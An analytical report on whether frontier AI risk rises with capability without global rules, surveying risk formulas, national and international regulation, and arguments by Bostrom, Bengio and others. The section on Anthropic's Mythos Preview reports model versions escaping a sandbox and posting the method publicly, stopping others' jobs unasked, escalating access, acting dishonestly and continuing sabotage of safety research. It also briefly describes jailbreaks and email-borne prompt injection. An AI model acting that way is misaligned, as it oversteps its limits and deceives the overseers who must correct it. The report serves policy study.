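# Does AI risk grow with capability when no global rules exist?

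## What the claim says and which rules exist

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, called frontier models, write software, answer technical questions and, when connected to other programs, carry out long series of actions on computers with little supervision. A small number of companies build them, most of them in the United States and China. Many researchers and a growing number of politicians think these systems become more dangerous as they become more capable, and that the danger will keep growing until governments agree on worldwide rules. Critics answer that better systems are also safer, that the technology spreads too slowly to do sudden harm, or that national law and commercial pressure can control the risk without a treaty.

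In this report, capability means what a system can do when someone uses it well, as measured by its performance on test tasks. Risk means the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely, whether in the model, around it or in the world where the model acts. A global framework means binding rules on AI development that cover every state with frontier developers, with compliance that others can verify.

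### Two statements in one

The claim says that AI risk grows with capability and that the lack of a global framework lets it grow. Either statement could be true without the other. A person may accept that more capable models bring more risk but expect national law to deal with it, or may want global rules for today's systems without thinking that future ones will be riskier.

Showing that risk rose in years without a global framework would not settle the matter either, because many other things were missing in those years too. To blame the missing framework, one needs a reason to think that worldwide rules would have achieved something national rules could not. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, collects three such reasons from the literature. The supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance requires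 states to cooperate. Harm from AI crosses borders. And states that compete with one another may neglect safety if no rules bind them all.

### What "risk grows" can mean

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, warns that powerful AI could cause severe and perhaps irreversible harm "without proper safeguards". This is a claim about gross risk, the risk a system would pose with no safeguards around it. It is hard to disagree with, since a model that can find flaws in software can do more damage in the wrong hands than a model that cannot. But people are exposed to residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, defences and rules have had their effect, and residual risk can fall while gross risk rises.

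The risk from one model also differs from the total risk from all models. A new model may be safer per use than the one it replaces, but total harm may still rise if ten times as many people use it for more serious work. Older models can also stay in use, because anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, can keep running it for years. A regulator who examines each new release separately can approve every one and miss the rise in total risk.

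Then there is the word "grows". Risk may simply go up as capability goes up, or it may go up faster than capability does. People often make the bolder statement in the form that capability is outrunning control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write that idea as a gap between two quantities that change over time:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI stands for the consequential things AI systems can do, and C_control for the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. If C_AI grows faster than C_control, the gap between them widens. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude little from this. A widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may have margin to spare, and a constant gap may already be unsafe. Neither quantity has an agreed unit.

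Whether risk grows faster or slower than capability depends on the unit used to measure capability, which the claim doesn't specify. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding by the UN's scientific panel on AI that the capacity of AI agents for software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months. Capability grows exponentially on that scale, but on a fixed test with a top score of 100%, the same progress slows as scores approach the maximum. A steady rise in risk would then be slower than the rise in capability on the first scale and faster on the second, even though the underlying facts are the same. The version of the claim that evidence could settle is simply that total residual risk rises as models become more capable.

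### Why capability is a source of risk and not risk itself

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, governance and the mathematics of risk. They describe risk modelling as an attempt to connect hazards, the likelihood of bad events and the size of the resulting harm. For AI, this means "moving beyond isolated measures of model capability". A test score provides none of those three. It leaves out who uses the system, what they give it access to, and whether anyone checks the result.

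Scholefield and colleagues report an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti about tests for dangerous capabilities. A model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous, because answering biology questions well is different from helping an amateur build a weapon. To find out, Righetti suggests something like a randomised trial comparing how far non-experts get with and without the model. Low capability is thus decent evidence of low risk from misuse, while high capability shows only that the risk could be high.

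Incapable systems also cause harm, for example by misreading a drug dose. Jackson and colleagues describe a risk assessment method, by Wisakanto and others, that covers hazards arising from both competence and incompetence. Greater capability should add hazards of the first kind and reduce those of the second.

Sienicki and Sienicki reject the simple inference that more capable AI means greater danger. For an AI system to cause a catastrophe by its own actions, they look for capability combined with autonomy, access to outside systems, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. People can also do severe harm by misusing a system with very little autonomy. Legislators nonetheless need something they can measure, and many have chosen the amount of computation used to train a model. Scholefield and colleagues call this an "initial filter", since more computation tends to bring more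 capability, and more capability can bring more risk.

### Four factors

A simple product keeps these distinctions in view:

expected harm = number of uses × failure rate per use × harm per failure × share of failures not stopped downstream

A failure is any use in which the system produces something harmful, whether it makes an error, helps a criminal or takes an action its user did not want. Harm per failure is the damage that follows if nothing intervenes. "Downstream" covers anyone or anything that can intervene after the system has acted, such as a pharmacist who questions a dose, a bank that blocks a transfer or an engineer who repairs a flaw before an attacker exploits it.

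The formula closely resembles Factor Analysis of Information Risk, which Jackson and colleagues regard as the most mature attempt to quantify cyber risk. That method splits risk into how often threatening events occur, how vulnerable the target is and how large the loss is. The four-factor formula further splits the frequency of events into the number of uses and the failure rate, because with AI one can rise while the other falls.

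Suppose a company replaces one model with a more capable one. All the numbers below are invented.

| | Earlier model | Later model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses per year | 1,000,000 | 20,000,000 | 20 times higher |
| Failure rate per use | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 times lower |
| Harm per failure | $1,000 | $3,000 | 3 times higher |
| Share of failures not stopped | 10% | 10% | none |
| Expected harm per year | $100,000 | $600,000 | 6 times higher |

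The company can truthfully announce that its new model fails a tenth as often, and harm per use has dropped from ten cents to three. Yet total harm to society is six times what it was, because the number of uses multiplied by the harm per failure rose 60-fold, while the failure rate fell only 10-fold. To keep total harm at its earlier level, the failure rate would have to fall 60-fold, to one in 60,000. Alternatively, with the tenfold improvement in place, downstream checks would have to let through about 1.7% of failures instead of 10%.

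The same formula gives gross risk if the failure rate is the one the model would have without its safeguards and the share of failures not stopped is 100%.

The formula is only a way of accounting for risk, and its factors influence one another. When a system fails less often, people use it more and check it less, so a lower failure rate can increase both the number of uses and the share of failures that go uncaught. Jackson and colleagues similarly criticize the simpler cyber models, which often treat their variables as independent. Sienicki and Sienicki object to any universal formula that multiplies risk factors, because fraud, accidents and loss of control work through different mechanisms. The remedy is to apply the formula to each kind of harm separately and add up the results.

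Expected values also don't show how bad the worst outcome could be. A one-in-a-million chance of losing a trillion dollars has the same expected cost as the certain loss of one million, but few governments would treat the two alike. A single failure might be enough to cause a harm that nobody could undo, and the number of ordinary uses would then matter little. There are also no good figures to use in the calculation. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what the state of the art in AI risk modelling is, and Bommasani and colleagues note that experts disagree about how probable the severe harms are.

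Still, the formula shows which terms each position emphasizes. People who expect risk to rise with capability point to the number of uses and the harm per failure, which both grow as companies give AI systems more work and more access. People who think safety improves with capability expect the failure rate to fall. Slow deployment would limit the number of uses and give institutions time to build downstream checks. Those who trust national rules and markets expect courts, insurers and regulators to reduce both the failure rate and the share of failures that get past those checks. Advocates of a global framework doubt that either will fall far enough while states compete.

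### What binds whom in December 2026

The European Union has binding rules aimed at frontier models. Its AI Act classes general-purpose models above a threshold of training computation as models "with systemic risk" and requires their providers to assess and reduce that risk. Under the timetable that legislators adopted in 2024, the European Commission's powers to demand documents, evaluate such models and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover start on 2 August 2026. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Act's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. Tanner and colleagues report that a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus delayed the Act's requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring, by 16 months. Those requirements are separate from the duties on frontier models.

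In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, though it also leaves the method of assessment open. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). At the federal level, Tanner and colleagues write that Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed in June 2026, lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release and expressly disclaims any licensing requirement.

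The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's preferred name for AI) is also voluntary, so a company that ignored it would break no law. Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company.

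China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require security assessments and algorithm registration for services that could sway public opinion. They do not apply to models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China, which excludes much of the work inside a frontier laboratory.

Above the national level, there is one treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024. It binds the states that ratify it, once five have done so. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets no limit on what developers may train, and China did not help negotiate it.

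The United Nations has the widest membership but the least power. All 193 member states could take part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, and Tanner and colleagues report that its mandate so far covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI supplies the evidence. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the panel's work. In the consultations before Geneva, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

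Some governments want much more. On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". According to Hindustan Times (2026), 22 leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Spain and South Africa. They want developers to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Their most ambitious proposal is a new institution under the UN that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds.

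That would come close to a global framework, but the text creates no institution, specifies no thresholds and binds nobody. At its launch, the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories. The absence of the United States and China matters most because, by the UN panel's figures, which Tanner and colleagues cite, the United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%.

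US and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and to set up a line for alerting each other to AI incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, from mid-November, quotes an investor who asks what would count as an incident and "who sits at each end". Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems that require big AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Even a perfect hotline would affect only the last two of the four factors, because it would limit the damage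 after a failure without making failures rarer.

The dialogue's declared aims are modest: exchanging good practice in testing models before release, keeping human judgment in command of the technology, and the alert channel. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed them on 10 November (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The Chinese state account is more general, saying that Xi called for closer coordination against safety risks and for AI that always remains under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts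 to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Neither account describes a way to check compliance, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

Officials had planned a separate round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. The outcome of that round is unconfirmed. None of the aims Bessent had listed would have limited what either country's companies may build. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters before the summit that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

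Other agreements are drawing countries into groups. In November the United States, the United Arab Emirates and eight more countries signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to the Emirati newspaper The National, it commits them to protect sensitive technology, critical infrastructure and supply chains for AI. These commitments mainly protect AI from theft and disruption, rather than protecting the public from AI. Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive" circles when a reporter asked about a declaration by the United States and nine other countries. China has its own project, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and Tanner and colleagues count 29 countries that have signed the agreement to establish it.

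The claim that there is no global framework is therefore accurate as of December 2026. No set of binding, verifiable rules on AI development covers both the United States and China, and the bodies that include both can only hold discussions, advise or, eventually, pass on warnings. It would be wrong to say there are no rules at all, because a Californian company that sells a frontier model in the EU has legal duties under both Californian and EU law. The EU duties apply equally to a Chinese competitor that enters the same market.

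## The case that risk rises with capability unless states act together

The broadest argument for the claim covers every technology and doesn't depend on AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do moderate harm or bring mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and one would be enough because nobody can un-invent a technology. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom credits to luck rather than wise policy.

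### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Building an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In his main example, Bostrom imagines that a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. A government that learned this could close its physics departments and confiscate glass, but scientists abroad would still make the same discovery. Soon many people would be able to destroy a city, and some would do it out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happens.

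The argument needs no increase in malice. If N people are able to carry out an attack, and each has a small, independent probability p of doing so in a given year, then

chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each person capable of an attack has a one in ten million chance of carrying one out in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one attack that year is 0.01% with 1,000 such people and over 99.99% with 100 million. A technology that replaces expertise increases the number of capable people, so a more capable AI model could make attacks more likely even if people's motives stayed the same.

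Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make its own devastation "extremely likely", unless it has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade.

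The "semi-anarchic default condition" is his name for a world order with three features, all present today. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make illegal acts by individuals or small groups virtually impossible. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake. Motives also vary widely, with many people and states pursuing their own interest and a few people, "the apocalyptic residual", willing to destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly themselves.

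The claim about AI is close to this one, with "AI capability" replacing technological development and "a global framework" replacing the exit. Both have the form "if A continues, B follows, unless C". Strictly speaking, neither implies safety once C is in place.

Bostrom's hypothesis concerns a threshold, whereas the claim about AI is that risk rises along with capability. His hypothesis could be true of a world in which risk stayed flat for a century and then jumped. The remedy he describes also goes much further than a set of rules for AI developers. He thinks that a general ability to stabilize a vulnerable world would require greatly amplified policing as well as global governance, and for some inventions, real-time surveillance of the whole world.

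How much an agreement between states would help depends on the kind of vulnerability. Bostrom distinguishes four:

| Type | Example | Why devastation follows | Would coordination between states help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuclear weapons that anyone can make | Destruction is so easy that a few malicious people suffice | Only if states also policed individuals everywhere |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | Powerful actors have an incentive to do something devastating | Yes, if it removed the incentive |
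| 2b | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Very many actors each gain from doing slight damage | Yes, if it changed what pays |
| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Everyone overlooks a hidden danger | No, because well-coordinated actors would also go ahead |

A race between AI developers most resembles Type 2a, and one of Bostrom's variations on the Manhattan Project shows why. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. In Bostrom's variation, the calculations leave a 1% chance of ending all life on Earth, and ruling it out would take ten more years of study. The project's leaders would want to wait, but they would also fear that Germany was building a bomb and that Hitler might not stop for a 1% risk, so they might test theirs anyway. Nobody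 in this story wants the catastrophe, and an agreement that both sides could trust would allow the ten years of study.

### Why frontier AI may be hard to contain

The urn analogy covers every possible invention, so it can't show that frontier AI is one of the dangerous ones. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) give reasons specific to AI in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by researchers from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They describe three problems that they think make regulating frontier models fundamentally different from regulating other software.

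They call one the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computation and data, but particular abilities, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes appeared suddenly, though some researchers doubt that these jumps are real. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task it might perform. Its abilities can also grow after release, when customers train it further on their own data, connect it to new tools or find better ways of instructing it. For example, asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers considerably. A model may therefore gain abilities that it didn't have when a regulator approved it.

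The deployment safety problem is that developers can't reliably make a model behave as they want. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusal. Attackers can also hide instructions in material that a model reads for someone else, such as an email that makes an assistant program send out its owner's private data. Harmful requests often look innocent. Persuasive text about a political topic may be ordinary office work or propaganda, and a developer can't tell which from the model alone.

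Advanced models can also spread beyond the companies that build them. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but vastly less to run, so far more people could afford to misuse one than to build one. Meta offered researchers access to the parameters of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Other groups commonly reproduced or improved on newly announced results within one to two years. Thieves can also steal a model before its release, and a rule that takes effect at release would come too late to prevent that.

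The problems make each other worse. A developer may release a model without knowing what it can do, fail to prevent its misuse, and then be unable to recall the copies. Anderljung and colleagues propose safety standards, reporting duties and possibly licences, and they say that much of their discussion of these remedies applies most directly to the United States. They accept that capability brings danger but do not conclude that only a global framework can contain it.

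European legislators took a similar position. Recital 110 of the EU AI Act describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities and reach, and lists other influences such as autonomy and access to tools. Recitals guide how courts and officials interpret a law but impose no duties. The Act's articles do impose binding duties based on that premise. They apply to the EU market, and the EU adopted them without waiting for other countries to do the same.

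### Competing wills

In his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio argues from the danger of AI to the need for global rules. He first observes that nobody knows how to make an AI system that is smarter than humans behave as its developers intend. This raises the technical problem of how to align and control such a system, and a political problem, which he calls the coordination problem.

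Bengio argues that if the coordination problem were solved perfectly, solving the technical problem would not be absolutely necessary. If everybody could agree and keep to the agreement, humanity could avoid any experiment with a non-trivial risk of producing an uncontrolled system. But humanity is "not a single mind but billions of them", divided into countries and companies with their own aims. Each gains by moving ahead, while the harm from a catastrophe would fall on everyone. Bengio compares this to fossil fuel companies and the climate. Economists call harm that a decision causes to people other than those who made it an externality.

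Bengio also expects the technical problem to get harder as systems improve, because better systems will find more loopholes in their instructions. A developer gives a system a goal and an approximate description of what it must not do. If the system can reach the goal without violating any reasonable reading of the restrictions, all goes well. If that is difficult, it has to search for a way to satisfy both, and a capable system will find readings that keep to the letter of the restrictions but defeat their purpose, much as a good tax lawyer does with tax law. Bengio expects AI systems to find loopholes in laws too. Governments now repair laws each time a company finds a gap, but he doubts that they would get many attempts against a system cleverer than the best legal team.

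### The best-aligned model and the riskiest

These arguments date from before 2025 and rely on forecasts and thought experiments. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic made a similar case about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was already using. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports its tests of the model, describes Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model the company had released "on essentially every dimension we can measure", meaning that it most consistently did what its developer intended. Yet the *System Card* also says that Mythos Preview probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model Anthropic had released.

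Anthropic explains this with a comparison to mountaineering. A seasoned guide is more careful than a novice but may put clients in greater danger, because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs in more remote places. For an AI model, the argument goes like this:

1. When a more capable model acts on a bad intention or misunderstands a request, it can do more harm. This applied especially to Mythos Preview because of its skill in cybersecurity.
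2. A more capable model often accomplishes a task in ways that an average user finds less intuitive, so casual supervision catches less.
3. Because the model usually works well, people give it more freedom and more powerful access, and watch it less closely. Anthropic says its own staff did exactly this.

A better-behaved model has a lower failure rate per use, which is one of the four factors. The first step raises the harm per failure, and the second raises the share of failures that nobody stops. The third raises both, because people hand over more consequential work and check less of it.

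Anthropic's staff saw a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told such a version to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did so, gaining broad access to the internet on the way, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. Another early version, asked to stop one evaluation job, stopped every similar job that other people were running, despite specific warnings to be careful.

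The measured rates of such behaviour are low:

| Behaviour | Rate | Out of | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round network restrictions | about 0.05% (0.01% succeeded) | training episodes | during training |
| Escalated its own access when blocked | about 0.2% | training episodes | during training |
| Tried to circumvent restrictions to finish a task | below 0.01% | monitored responses in internal use | earlier versions and, to a lesser extent, the final one |
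| Behaved in a clearly dishonest way | below 0.0002% | monitored responses in internal use | earlier versions; no clear case in the final one |
| Took a destructive action under pressure | 0.3% | simulated test cases | final |
| Continued an attempt to compromise safety research | 12%, later 7% | external tests that began with such an attempt already under way | two unreleased versions |

The rates have different denominators, so nobody can add or rank them. A test that deliberately tempts the model will produce more failures than ordinary office work. A low rate still produces many events when use is heavy. At a rate of 0.0002%, an illustrative one billion responses would include 2,000 clearly dishonest acts.

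In the last row, Mythos Preview did worse than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, which continued the attempt to compromise research in only 3% of cases. When Mythos Preview continued, its visible output departed from its written reasoning in 65% of cases, against 5% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic regards this as a fairly narrow weakness, because a model would first have to begin such sabotage by itself, and the external evaluators saw no sabotage in tests that didn't prompt it. Mythos Preview did better on most other measures. For example, people who tried to misuse it in tests succeeded less than half as often as with Opus 4.6.

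Anthropic found that the model most often tried to circumvent restrictions when it lacked the access a task required or when an outage or bug blocked the work. This fits Bengio's account well, because in those cases the model couldn't easily reach its goal within the rules. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish the assigned task by unwanted means and had no hidden aim of its own.

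A companion document, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), uses the observations to assess the overall risk that the model tampers with an organization's systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. It could do this by leaving hidden weaknesses in software, for instance, or by spoiling safety research. The assessment covers both how likely the model is to try and how likely it is to succeed despite monitoring and security. Anthropic judges the risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". It concludes that keeping safeguards at their present level isn't enough as capability grows, and that progress on them has to speed up.

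### Where the inference is weak

Bostrom's conclusion about mass destruction by individuals depends on an invention that is both very destructive and easy enough to use, and such an invention may not be possible. The easier it is to use, the less destructive it has to be. He considers a bomb of a few kilotons that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build, and thinks it might not be enough to devastate civilization, since most cities would probably survive. A pathogen that took the same effort and could kill billions from one release would be enough. These examples show what such an invention would look like, but they aren't evidence that one is possible, and Bostrom himself says it is an open question whether his vulnerable world hypothesis is true.

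Bostrom adds that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. A clean record is weak evidence against it. If each major invention had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a black ball, a run of 500 harmless ones would still occur about 61% of the time. But the same reasoning weakens his statement that humanity has "just been lucky", because we would also see 500 harmless inventions in a row if there were no black balls. The urn model also ignores how inventions affect one another. A vaccine or a software repair, for example, can remove the danger of an earlier invention. Bostrom allows for this when he writes that vulnerabilities can close as well as open.

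Bengio argues that, given the stakes, anyone who concludes there is nothing to worry about needs very strong evidence. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing harm on the level of extinction. This is a good reply to people who dismiss the danger, but it does much less to show that danger rises with each gain in capability, or that only states acting together can reduce it. A cautious person might equally favour strict national licensing or funding for defences.

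The Mythos argument is better evidence because it concerns a real system, but it shows only that risk can rise while behaviour improves. Suppose the failure rate falls by a factor f while the product of the other three factors rises by a factor g. Risk rises if g is greater than f. Anthropic's three steps are reasons to think that g exceeds 1, but they don't imply that it exceeds f. The company judged that g did exceed f for this one model compared with its predecessors, but it could not quantify either factor.

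Part of g also depends on choice, since a company can keep supervising a reliable model closely or refuse it access to important systems. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, largely because of the model's cyber capabilities, and limited it to selected partners for defensive use. No treaty required this, and according to the company, neither did its own safety policy.

Some of the reported increase in risk reflects lower confidence rather than observed harm. Anthropic says it is less sure than before that the model wouldn't attempt anything dangerous, partly because of the circumventing behaviour it had seen and partly because its assessment becomes less reliable as a model grows more capable, including at acting covertly. A sceptic may object that the second reason reflects the tester's ignorance rather than anything about the model.

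A defender of the claim would say that this ignorance is part of the danger and also grows with capability. An analysis of the model's internal activity found signs in about 29% of transcripts from the main test suite that it was privately considering whether it was being tested. Before the first wide internal release, Anthropic gave several teams 24 hours to look for serious problems. They missed the most worrying behaviours, which emerged only when staff began using the model for work. The unexpected capabilities problem therefore arose even within the company that built the model, which had a strong incentive to find any faults.

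I expect the disagreement to depend on what happens to safeguards. Anthropic says it would probably assess the risk as higher for a much more capable future model with similar tendencies. It sees no fundamental barrier to faster progress on safeguards at current and near-future capability levels, though it calls success "far from guaranteed". So its evidence supports a weaker version of the claim, that risk rises with capability unless safeguards keep up.

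### What the lack of global rules adds

The three steps of the Mythos argument would apply even in a world with one government and one AI company. The company's staff would still come to trust a reliable model and check it less. Models would still have surprising capabilities, and it would still be difficult to make them refuse harmful requests, because both problems are technical. Global rules could require more testing or slow development until researchers understood more, but a national law can also require testing.

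If a company in one country publishes a dangerous model's parameters, people in every other country can download them, even if their own laws forbid it. Bostrom suggests partly addressing a similar problem in biology by having a few closely monitored firms make DNA to order, so that nobody needs their own machine. Keeping the most dangerous AI models on their developers' servers would follow the same principle. This approach would fail if one state with a frontier developer did not take part, but states without such a developer matter less as long as nobody steals a model and takes it there.

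The lack of global rules matters most to this argument because of competition between developers. In Bengio's account, developers take risks they would all prefer to avoid because none can trust the others to stop. A national law can solve this problem for two companies in California but not for an American company and a Chinese one, which is where the case for an international agreement is strongest.

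Such an agreement would have to be verifiable, and Bengio admits that this is hard with AI because software is easy to alter and hide. He has some hope for controls on the chips that advanced training requires, since few companies make them and designers might be able to build in limits that permit only approved uses. These controls could fail if someone found a way to train models with far less computation. They also wouldn't be enough if thieves could copy a finished model, because running or adapting one doesn't take the newest chips. A realistic framework would fall well short of the perfect coordination in his argument, and the technical problem would still need solving.

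In its risk report, Anthropic says it believes its verdict of "very low" risk would hold for the whole industry if every developer had similar models and practices, but nothing currently ensures that they do. In the system card, the company calls it "alarming" that the world seems on course to develop superhuman systems quickly without stronger mechanisms to ensure safety across the industry. A common rule could make one company's practices the minimum for its competitors. It would need to be international only to the extent that those competitors work under different governments.

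## The case that safety improves along with capability

Total harm can fall as models improve if the failure rate drops faster than the other three factors rise. People who expect this give three reasons. Technology makes societies richer, and richer societies spend more on safety. Capable models can do safety research. And a model that understands people better should more often do what they mean.

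### Safety as a luxury

The first reason applies to every dangerous technology, and its most careful statement is an economic model. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) examine the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. They concede that technology makes the world more dangerous if nobody responds, then work out what happens if society can pay to reduce the danger.

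In the model, the level of technology, A, is also the most that people could consume. A planner chooses the share x that they do consume:

C = A · x

Society gives up the remaining share, 1 − x, for safety. It may spend that share on something like early detection of pandemics, or lose it by banning profitable but risky methods of production. The hazard rate, roughly the probability of catastrophe per year, is

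δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of the hazard. Since α is positive, better technology raises the hazard for any fixed x. Lowering x reduces the hazard, and because β is greater than 1, the first cuts to x reduce it most.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that β is greater than α, which means society can lower the hazard even as technology advances. Their simulation uses α = 1 and β = 2. With those values, if technology doubles and people go on consuming the same share, x, the hazard doubles. If they instead go on consuming the same amount and put all the gains from the new technology into safety, x halves and the hazard falls to half its old level.

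Whether the planner makes that choice depends on how much the lost consumption is worth. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When consumption doubles, the value of one more unit falls to half its previous level if γ is 1, and to about 35% if γ is 1.5. In a poor society, an extra unit is worth a lot compared with the future, so the planner gives up nothing and the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, they have more to lose and value an extra unit less, so the planner starts cutting x. If γ is greater than 1, the hazard then falls. Economists call a rise followed by a fall a Kuznets curve, after a similar hypothesis about inequality.

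The hazard has to fall fast enough, because even a small constant risk per year makes catastrophe certain in the end. The chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−X), where X is the hazard added up over all future time, so survival is possible only if X is finite. That depends on γ:

| Value of γ | Hazard rate in the long run | Long-run survival |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Settles at a positive constant | Impossible |
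| Exactly 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/t | Impossible, because the sum of 1/t grows without limit |
| Above 1 | Falls exponentially | Possible |

The planner sets x so that the benefit of consuming 1% more equals the expected damage from the extra hazard. The benefit is proportional to C^(1−γ), so if γ is above 1, it shrinks towards zero as people get richer. The value of civilization's future approaches a ceiling, so the hazard has to shrink too for the two sides to stay equal. This holds at any positive discount rate, so the result doesn't require the planner to care much about the distant future.

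Trammell and Aschenbrenner use γ = 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomic research. Their simulation begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and puts today's hazard at about 0.1% a year. The hazard keeps rising until about 2049, and the chance of long-run survival from today is about 65%. They chose some of the parameters to make the curve easy to see, so the 2049 date isn't a forecast.

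Safety in this model is also very expensive. If technology grows at 2% a year, the share of potential consumption that people actually consume shrinks by 1.2% a year in the long run. After a century at that rate, people would consume about 30% of what they could. For comparison, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure is much too low for their purposes, because it leaves out the consumption that regulation prevents and spending that also serves other aims. The world does show some signs of the shift they describe. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) interprets the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy as a "pivot to safety".

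The model also provides an argument against slowing progress, because faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology and brings forward the wealth that pays for safety. In the simulation, a sudden ten-year leap in technology today raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

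### One planner for the whole world

The most important assumption for the claim about AI is that a single planner sets x for all of humanity. That is more coordination than any proposed AI treaty would bring, so the model can't show that a global framework is unnecessary. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which restates an earlier version of the model, notes that a lack of coordination could stop the risk from falling. In a 2019 forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the paper's original title, the researcher Carl Shulman raised the related objection that a state fearing conquest may pay for dangerous technology however rich its citizens are.

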